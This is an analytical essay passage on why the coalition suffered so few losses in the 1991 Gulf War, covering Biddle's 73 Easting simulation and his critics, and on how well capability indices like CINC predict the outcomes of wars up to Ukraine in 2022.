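Biddle's own explanation is that skill and technology each increased the other's effect. Armies have always made mistakes, but new weapons made those mistakes far more dangerous. A badly hidden position is a small problem against infantry whose machine guns are effective only within 100 metres, but it can be fatal against a tank whose crew can see through a sandstorm and hit with their first shot. He points to three Iraqi errors.

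The first was how the Guard protected its tanks. Western armies dig a tank into the ground and hide the soil. The Guard left its vehicles on the surface and piled loose sand around them in banks called berms. American shells went through the sand and the vehicle behind it and out the other side. The berms were also the only thing to see on the flat desert, and American crews fired at any they found, whether or not they could see a tank.

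The Guard's outposts also failed to warn the main position. One captured lieutenant said he learned of the attack when the turret blew off the tank next to his. The lack of warning mattered more than usual because Iraqi crews had learned from the bombing that aircraft attacked vehicles, so they left their tanks mostly empty and sheltered some distance away. When the first American shells landed, many thought it was another air raid and took cover or stayed under it. In one American troop's sector, 18 minutes passed before anyone saw the Iraqis return fire. Prisoners from Medina Ridge gave similar accounts, and American gunners there shot men running back to their tanks. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty.

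Iraqi artillery did very little to help the defenders. The *Battle of 73 Easting* account lists artillery among their weapons, but the gunners could not adjust their fire onto moving vehicles or concentrate it on fixed points as the Americans drove past. The Iraqi night counterattack had almost no artillery support and no smoke to hide it.

American troops needed skill to use these openings. The regiment kept a tight formation through a long advance in a sandstorm. Its crews hit their targets with 182 of the 215 shots they fired, a better rate than peacetime gunnery standards required.

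McMaster's account differs from Biddle's on two points. McMaster says that the scouts in the observation bunker warned the troops in the village before being captured, and that he drove through a minefield, although Biddle writes that the Guard's positions had virtually no mines. The accounts of the warning are easier to reconcile, because it evidently got no further than the village. Major Mohammed later told the Americans that he first learned of the attack when a soldier rushed into his bunker shouting about tanks. McMaster is more credible on the mines, because he was there and Biddle's source says only that there were no "systematic" minefields. The Iraqi defence was probably better planned than Biddle suggests, but carried out just as badly as he says.

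### The simulation of 73 Easting

Biddle tested his argument with the detailed records of 73 Easting and the Army's Janus program, which represents each vehicle separately. He could change one feature of the battle and rerun it with the rest unchanged. The runs varied two Iraqi errors (vehicles above ground and no warning), two American advantages (thermal sights and air supremacy) and the American formation. The real American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

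| Iraqi errors | American technology | American formation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the battle | Full | Concentrated | 2 |
| Vehicles above ground only | Full | Concentrated | about 2 |
| No warning only | Full | Concentrated | 5 |
| Neither | Full | Concentrated | almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 16 |
| Vehicles above ground only | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 39 |
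| Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | Concentrated | 40 |
| Both | Full | Strung out | more than 25 |

Correcting only one Iraqi error hardly changed the result. Giving the Iraqis a warning added almost nothing to American losses, and digging in their tanks added three vehicles. Correcting both errors raised American losses to almost 50 vehicles, more than 70 per cent of the force, and cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. If the two effects had added up, American losses would have been about 5.

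Either error alone made the Iraqi tanks easy targets. If the tanks were above ground, American thermal sights could find them at long range even when their crews were ready. If the crews were away from their tanks, the Americans could get close and destroy the vehicles however well they were dug in. With both errors corrected, a tank would have stayed completely below ground, hidden from thermal sights, until its commander saw an American vehicle. It would then have driven up a ramp just far enough to fire, at a range where both sides could see each other.

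In the runs without thermal sights, air supremacy helped the Americans by keeping many Iraqi crews out of their tanks. When the Iraqis made both errors, the Americans lost only 16 vehicles, because many Iraqi crews were still outside their tanks when the Americans arrived. American losses rose to 39 vehicles when the Iraqis were warned, and to 40 when the Americans instead lacked air supremacy, because in both cases the crews were already in their tanks.

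The Americans' skill mattered too. In the last run they had every technological advantage and the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the regiment arrived in small groups spread over 30 kilometres. The leading groups destroyed many Iraqi vehicles at long range, but not enough. The surviving vehicles then hit the Americans as they came into view.

### What the simulation can establish

In the first row of the table, the simulated Americans lost two vehicles and the real ones lost one to Iraqi fire. Christenson and Zirkle, who built the simulation, had planned to adjust the data and settings until the results agreed with history, so the match shows that the program can reproduce the battle but is weak evidence that it can predict a different one. They also wrote that they did not intend the work to verify Janus.

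The simulated vehicles followed the same routes in every run. A real commander who had lost a third of his vehicles might have stopped, called for artillery or gone another way, so the figure of almost 50 may be too high. McMaster told Biddle's colleagues that he would have planned the attack the same way in all the cases, but he might still have changed the plan once he started losing tanks.

Janus also assumes that soldiers on both sides are as skilled as Americans unless the user enters particular mistakes. The Iraqis in the fourth row therefore shoot, maintain their vehicles and coordinate their fire to American standards, as Biddle acknowledges. The run tests how the American weapons would do against a skilled enemy with Iraqi equipment, not against the real Guard with better-dug positions and a working radio.

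The Army ran its own version, in which the Iraqis dug their tanks in up to the turret but could not hide them completely. American losses were then much closer to those in Biddle's runs with only one error corrected. How the tanks were dug in thus seems to account for most of the increase in American losses.

A simulation like this can show that an explanation is coherent and that causes that look minor alone can have a large effect together. Its results are fairly convincing on the direction of each effect, because the reasons are easy to follow and don't depend much on the program. But it can't establish that a skilled Iraqi brigade would have destroyed 50 vehicles rather than 15.

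### Biddle's critics

*International Security* published three responses to Biddle's article in 1997. He answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997). The critics' arguments given here come from that reply.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Stephen Biddle had based almost his whole analysis on a computer model of one short battle, 73 Easting, and had left out air power. They thought bombing had blinded and battered the Iraqi army so badly that the units that survived to fight made no difference. Thomas Keaney, a co-author of the summary of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, made a similar argument and thought 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis had rarely massed on such a front.

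Biddle replied that the simulation takes up about eight of the article's 40 pages and that air power is central to his theory, because it kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks. The Iraqis moved five divisions into VII Corps' path after the ground war began, so they were not as blind and immobile as supposed. That force covered more than 80 kilometres, and 73 Easting accounted for only 15 of them. VII Corps' other battles against it were just as one-sided. Bombing also could not have caused all the Iraqis' mistakes, because they had fought poorly against Iran too, with hardly any threat from the air.

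Biddle is persuasive about the blocking force. His answer about the simulation is weaker, because the simulation matters more to his argument than its eight pages suggest. No Iraqi unit in 1991 fought with anything like American skill, so the war has no example of the M1A1 meeting a skilled defender. For the half of his argument that concerns skilled defenders, Biddle depends on the Janus simulation and the National Training Center.

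Mahnken and Watts also proposed their own explanation, which they called "situation awareness". They argued that the coalition lost so few soldiers because its troops knew much better than the Iraqis what was happening around them. This fits 73 Easting, where the coalition commander had satellite navigation and the Iraqi commander didn't know he was under attack. But Mahnken and Watts illustrated the idea with Khafji and an Iraqi counterattack on the Marines at the Burqan oilfield in Kuwait. Biddle pointed out that the Iraqis surprised the coalition at the start of both battles and still lost badly.

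The political scientist Daryl Press accepted that the coalition had better technology and better soldiers, but argued that either alone would have been enough. He concluded that skill was sufficient because Marines with fairly basic equipment repelled Iraqi armour at Burqan without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi T-72s fired at M1A1s from very close range and failed to stop them. Press took this as evidence that the M1A1 was nearly invulnerable, however skilled the enemy.

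Biddle answered that repelling an attack is much easier than assaulting a prepared position, and that the coalition was assaulting prepared positions in most of its battles. At Wadi al-Batin at least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored only between 4 and 11 hits, so the battle doesn't show how skilled defenders would have done. The Iraqis destroyed four M1A1s there with shots into the side or rear, where the armour is weaker. Skilled defenders try to get such shots, and in the Second World War about 70 per cent of German gun hits on American Sherman tanks were on the side or rear.

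Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory, and he may well be right that an advantage in either skill or technology would have produced one, as Israel's skill did in 1967. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's losses were a tenth of Israel's. Because Israel also had the advantage in skill, his explanation needs something that was new in 1991.

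Biddle conceded in this exchange that he suspected the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had had American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. If he was right, the coalition needed modern weapons and an enemy whose mistakes left it exposed to them, but it didn't need better technology than the Iraqis had.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), his essays on artificial intelligence, as evidence that a technological lead is decisive. If Biddle is right, the war supports that claim only for a skilled army fighting an unskilled one. Biddle allowed that future weapons might change this.

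### What forecasters could have known in 1990

Several of the causes were public knowledge before the war. American bookshops sold a guide that gave the ranges of both sides' tanks. About three months before the bombing began, the ABC programme *Nightline* broadcast a war game in which a wide left hook was the best move. Newspapers had reported that Iraqi officers coped badly with surprise. A careful forecaster could have concluded, as John Mearsheimer did, that the coalition would have a large advantage in weapons and skill.

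The combined effect of the two advantages was much harder to predict. No army had previously fought with both thermal sights and complete control of the air against an enemy that hid its tanks so badly. The closest test was at the National Training Center, where the side with Soviet-style tanks usually won, so an analyst who relied on those results would have forecast more casualties. Skill was also difficult to compare across armies. Even in 1996, Biddle complained that researchers had studied how weapons perform for more than thirty years but had put almost no effort into studying how well different armies use them.

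Other causes did not yet exist in 1990. Iraqi engineers began work on the Republican Guard's blocking positions only about two weeks before the battle, so nobody could have known earlier how poor they would be. Iraqi crews started sleeping away from their tanks because of a bombing campaign that lasted far longer than most forecasters expected. The sandstorm of 26 February happened by chance and favoured the coalition, which had thermal sights. Saddam could also have chosen to defend Kuwait City street by street, which American planners feared until the end.

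An analyst who simulated an attack on a Guard brigade before the war would not have known which Iraqi mistakes to include, and would probably have started with something like the run in which the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles.

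## Whether size and rank predict the outcome of other wars

A ranking that misled forecasters about the Gulf War could still predict the outcomes of most wars. Political scientists have tested such rankings against two centuries of conflict. Most of them use the composite index of national capability (CINC), which includes population and industry as well as armed forces. By that index, Iraq was far weaker than the United States.

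### What the index would have predicted in 1991

The Correlates of War Project, whose data Claudio Cioffi-Revilla used for his forecast, gives every independent state a CINC score for each year since 1816. The current edition, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs to 2022. The score combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

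The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains the calculation. For each component, researchers add up the amounts for all states and divide each state's amount by the total. A country with 300,000 soldiers in a world with 20 million has a share of 0.015. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

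A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 therefore scores 0.031, or 3.1 per cent of the world's capabilities.

Rounded world statistics for 1990 give approximate scores for the two main opponents in the Gulf. The project's own scores may differ a little, especially because urban population depends heavily on what counts as a city.

| Component | US share of world total | Iraqi share of world total |
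|---|---|---|
| Total population | 5% | 0.3% |
| Urban population | 5% | 0.6% |
| Iron and steel | 12% | 0% |
| Energy consumption | 24% | 0.2% |
| Military spending | 29% | 1% |
| Military personnel | 8% | 4% |
| CINC | 0.138 | 0.010 |

On these figures, the United States was about 14 times as strong as Iraq. Researchers usually turn two scores into a capability ratio, one side's score divided by the sum of both. An even match gives 0.5, and the United States against Iraq gives 0.138 ÷ 0.148, or 0.93. The index therefore predicts the right winner, but nearly every forecaster did so without it. It can't predict how long the war would last or how many casualties there would be, because no rule converts the ratio into either.

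About two thirds of Iraq's score comes from its soldiers. Iraq had roughly half as many people in uniform as the United States, but only a small fraction of the American military budget and almost no steel industry. People who judged Iraq by the size of its army were using the only component on which it ranked high. Whether that army was the fourth or ninth largest in the world makes little difference here, because crediting Iraq with 1.5 million men instead of a million raises its score only to about 0.0135, still a tenth of the American one.

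### What the index leaves out

The project designed CINC to measure general capabilities, not to forecast wars. Its documentation leaves open how far these capabilities account for success in war, but says there is "mounting evidence that the two differ in important ways".

The project left out geography because a country's location matters only in relation to a particular opponent. It also left out the competence of leaders and officers, reasoning that competence affects how efficiently a state uses its resources, not how many it has. That is a reasonable definition of material capability, but most explanations of the coalition's low losses in 1991 are about how well each side used what it had. The index also treats equal amounts as equally valuable, so a recruit with two weeks' training, like those Anthony Cordesman describes, counts as much as a Republican Guard tank commander.

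The rules for counting soldiers exclude reservists and use each army's size on 1 January, so the 1990 entry for Iraq describes its army seven months before the invasion of Kuwait. The men Iraq called up that August could affect only the 1991 entry, and only if they were still serving on 1 January 1991.

According to the documentation, governments may exaggerate their troop numbers to deter an enemy, but these distortions mostly even out because the project's sources draw on several estimates. The main published estimates of the Iraqi force in the Gulf War, however, all shared the same mistake, so comparing them would not have exposed it. Some of the other components have codes that grade the quality of each figure, but military personnel has none.

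An error in one component can change the whole score. An early edition of the data listed 15.2 million Russian military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting the error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Missing data can also change a score, because the project averages whatever components it has. About one score in six is based on fewer than six components. If Iraq's steel output were recorded as missing instead of zero, its score would rise by a fifth.

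### How well the index picks winners

Stephen Biddle, who had attributed the 1991 result to the combination of skill and technology, later tested the standard measures of capability in his book *Military Power* (2004). He found that they did little better than a coin toss at picking the winners of wars since 1900. He argued that how an army uses its forces matters most, and none of those measures includes this.

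Researchers who test a measure only on wars have few cases. Someone who guessed the winners of 50 wars by flipping a coin would get between 18 and 32 right about 19 times in 20, so a measure that correctly predicted 30 winners might be no better than guessing. Researchers can get many more cases by including militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes never become wars.

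Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how these disputes ended. They then used the same data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, they used the six components as separate predictors instead of averaging them. They then combined the predictions of an "ensemble" of statistical models to estimate the probability that each side would win.

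The new score was an order of magnitude better than the old ratio, which has to refer to the improvement over a baseline guess, because a measure that is right even a fifth of the time can't become right ten times as often. If the old ratio improved on the baseline by one per cent, the new score would improve on it by about ten per cent, and most of the uncertainty would remain.

The result does show that some of CINC's weakness comes from averaging its components. A country with 6 per cent of the world's soldiers and nothing else has the same score as one with 1 per cent of everything, and Iraq in 1990 was close to the first kind. A model fitted to past disputes using the separate components can account for the tendency of two such countries to fare differently. It cannot account for training or morale, except where these are correlated with money or industry.

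Carroll and Kenkel also repeated 18 published analyses that had used the capability ratio as a control variable. Replacing the ratio with their score usually made the models fit better, including on cases not used to fit them. In a further study, of whether states fight when their share of benefits doesn't match their power, using the score reversed the original conclusion.

*The Balance of Power and War* puts less weight on the choice of measure. It reports that many of the measures are strongly correlated and suggests that switching between them seldom makes a massive difference. The two views can be reconciled. Any sensible measure puts the United States above Iraq and Russia above Ukraine, so the measures will correlate strongly across all countries. They differ most when opponents are close in strength or strong in different ways, which is when forecasters most need help.

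### Measures based on wealth

Other researchers have gone back to economic output, but tried to subtract the part that a government can't use in a war. Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross indicators such as population and GDP mislead because they count a country's assets without its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and administer it. Beckley therefore wants to measure net resources, which he approximates by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. If two economies are the same size, the one with fewer, richer people scores higher.

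In 2020, Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed a related measure, "surplus domestic product", which *The Balance of Power and War* explains is GDP minus the minimum needed to keep the population alive. If subsistence costs $1,000 a head, a country of 18 million people with an income of $2,500 each has a surplus of $27 billion, 40 per cent less than its GDP of $45 billion. For a country of 250 million with $23,000 each, the surplus is just over 4 per cent less than its GDP of $5,750 billion.

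Those two countries roughly match Iraq and the United States in 1990, measured in dollars adjusted for local prices. The American advantage then depends enormously on the choice of measure:

| Measure | US advantage over Iraq |
|---|---|
| Military personnel | 2 to 1 |
| CINC | 14 to 1 |
| GDP | 130 to 1 |
| GDP above subsistence | 200 to 1 |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | 1,200 to 1 |

All five measures predict the same winner, so the Gulf War can't show which of them is best. The 1,200 to 1 ratio in 1990 was also not enough to forecast light casualties. North Vietnam was poorer than Iraq, so the same calculation would probably have given the United States an even larger advantage in the Vietnam War, where more than 47,000 Americans died in battle.

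A better argument for income per head is that it may stand in for skill. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Beckley challenged studies that credited military success to democracy, Western culture, education and good relations between soldiers and civilians. If those studies were right, he noted, much research on international relations had used a flawed measure of power. According to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly (2010), he found that rich countries tend to have all four, and that democracy and culture no longer explained differences in military power once he held GDP per head constant. Democracy even seemed to make countries weaker.

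This finding suggests another explanation for John Mueller's remark that Arab armies had always done badly against European-style ones. The Arab countries were also poorer, and a poor country has fewer technicians to maintain tanks and fewer educated men to train as officers. The finding would have helped someone in 1990 who knew Iraq's income but had no reliable report on its army. It explains individual wars less well. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Beckley treats Vietnam as the exception that proves the rule, but a forecaster doesn't know whether the next war will be another exception.

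*The War Ledger*, an earlier book by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler on the causes and consequences of major wars, offers a political explanation for such exceptions. It finds that who wins depends on a government's ability to mobilise its resources as well as on how many it has. This explanation fits North Vietnam well but Iraq badly, at least if mobilisation is measured crudely, for example by the share of men in uniform. Iraq had put nearly half its able-bodied men of military age into uniform, and many of them then went home or surrendered.

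### Why wars are a biased sample

Even a very good measure of power could do badly in these tests, because wars are not a random selection of possible fights. A government that expects to lose usually gives way before the fighting starts. Suppose 100 weak countries each face an opponent ten times as strong by this measure. Ninety back down. The other ten fight because they have some advantage that the measure leaves out, such as mountains or a more determined army, and four of them win. The measure then correctly predicts the outcome of 96 of the 100 confrontations, but only six of the ten wars.

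Very easy victories can also be missing from the data. Comparing the Iraqi and Kuwaiti armies in August 1990 would have correctly predicted that Iraq would overrun Kuwait, but the invasion killed too few soldiers to count as a separate war in the Correlates of War data.

*The Balance of Power and War* has some evidence on how often unequal countries fight, based on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. It allows for distance, shared borders, major-power status and the time since the pair last clashed. In one version of the test, a country was more likely to start a confrontation if it was more powerful relative to the other. Doubling the power ratio raised the odds by about 6 per cent, so the odds would be about 25 per cent higher for a country 14 times as strong as its neighbour than for one of equal strength. In another version, which ignored who started the confrontation, more unequal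 pairs were less likely to fight.

Both results can be true, although the chapter presents them as a puzzle because they seem to support rival theories. If two equal countries each start three confrontations over a long period, the pair has six. If the stronger of two unequal countries starts four and the weaker starts almost none, the stronger country is more aggressive than either of the equals, but the pair has fewer confrontations. The second result matters for testing CINC because it suggests that lopsided contests are underrepresented among actual conflicts. However, the chapter finds that the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the probability of conflict in either version, so this kind of selection may not account for all of the index's poor record.

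Sides that go to war often disagree about who is stronger or which kind of strength will matter. Saddam Hussein, for example, had counted on American reluctance to accept casualties. If both governments had judged the situation the same way, one of them would have had good reason to settle. Wars are therefore unusually likely to involve a government that has misjudged its chances, and a ranking that both sides could look up in a yearbook evidently did not resolve their disagreement.

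In a study of miscalculation as a cause of war, Lindley and Schildkraut looked at how often the side that started a war won it. Initiators won 55 per cent of 79 wars between 1815 and 1991 but only 33 per cent of the 23 since 1945, so they must have won nearly two thirds of the earlier wars. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large, even with only 23 wars in the later period. Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation is becoming more common, and add that relative power is often a poor predictor of outcomes.

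A government can also judge its opponent correctly but misjudge who else will join the war. In August 1990, Iraq judged Kuwait's army correctly but misjudged the size of the coalition that would come to Kuwait's aid. The side that started the Gulf War lost if the war began with Iraq's invasion, but won if it began with the coalition's bombing.

### Forecasts after 1991

Before the United States invaded Iraq again in 2003, forecasters could learn from the Gulf War. Michael O'Hanlon estimated that about 100 to 5,000 Americans would die. The low end of his range was below the number killed in action in 1991, even though the army would now have to take Baghdad.

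The invasion began on 20 March, and American troops held central Baghdad by 9 April. About 140 Americans had died by 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. That toll was near the low end of O'Hanlon's range. Iraq still had more soldiers than the invading force, so a planner who required a three-to-one advantage would have called off a successful invasion.

About 4,400 Americans had died in Iraq by August 2010, when the American combat mission formally ended. That is also within O'Hanlon's range, but only by coincidence, because he was estimating deaths in a war to remove Saddam and most of these deaths came during the occupation that followed. No ranking of armies could have predicted them. The Correlates of War Project leaves insurgents out of its count of military personnel, so the count excludes the people who did most of the killing after 2003.

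Official troop estimates were also a very poor guide to who would fight in Afghanistan. On 8 July 2021 President Joe Biden said that a Taliban takeover was not inevitable, and compared some 300,000 well-equipped Afghan government troops with about 75,000 Taliban, a four-to-one advantage. Kabul fell 38 days later. The 300,000 included police as well as soldiers, and many existed only on payrolls. As in Iraq in 1991, large numbers of the rest surrendered or went home.

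In 2022 many analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within days or weeks. Global Firepower, a website that ranks the world's armed forces, ranked Russia second and Ukraine 22nd that January. In early February General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion, and that 4,000 Russian and 15,000 Ukrainian soldiers could die. Russia invaded on 24 February. About six weeks later its troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv without taking it. By September the Russian government had acknowledged that nearly 6,000 of its soldiers had died, and outside estimates were several times higher.

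Part of the mistake was counting soldiers who were elsewhere, which had also inflated the count of Iraq's army in 1990. Russia had about 900,000 people on active service and Ukraine about 200,000. But Russia had gathered no more than 190,000 around Ukraine by the American estimate, which included separatist fighters, so the two sides started with roughly equal numbers. Ukraine then called up its reservists, whom CINC doesn't include.

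In a 2024 post-mortem for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien concluded that analysts had overrated the Russian military and underrated Ukraine's. O'Brien has since argued more broadly, according to The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*, that experts have stretched the term "great power" so far that they could apply it to an economically weak and corrupt Russia. He also objects to treating power as something that people can count, compare and use to predict a war. *Why War Still Surprises* accepts that the United States has enough advantages to impose its will on a country as poor as Venezuela, but adds that matters are rarely so simple.

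O'Brien's objection is persuasive about forecasts like the one for Kyiv, which inferred a timetable from a large difference in resources. It goes too far if it is applied to every prediction based on counting resources. Carroll and Kenkel made better predictions from the same six components that make up CINC, which would have been impossible if the numbers contained no information.

In both the 1991 Gulf War and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, forecasters overrated a large army with a great deal of Soviet-designed equipment. Iraq was defending and Russia was attacking, so forecasts of the attacker's losses were far too high in 1991 and far too low in 2022. The Gulf War therefore doesn't provide a simple correction for other forecasts. Dividing every estimate of an attacker's casualties by ten because of the 1991 error would have made the 2022 forecast even less accurate.

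The comparison of resources became more relevant to Ukraine as the war went on. A country's population, steel and energy are poor predictors of what its army can do in 72 hours, but they affect how many soldiers and shells it can replace over several years. The coalition's ground war in 1991 ended after four days, before either side needed to replace much.
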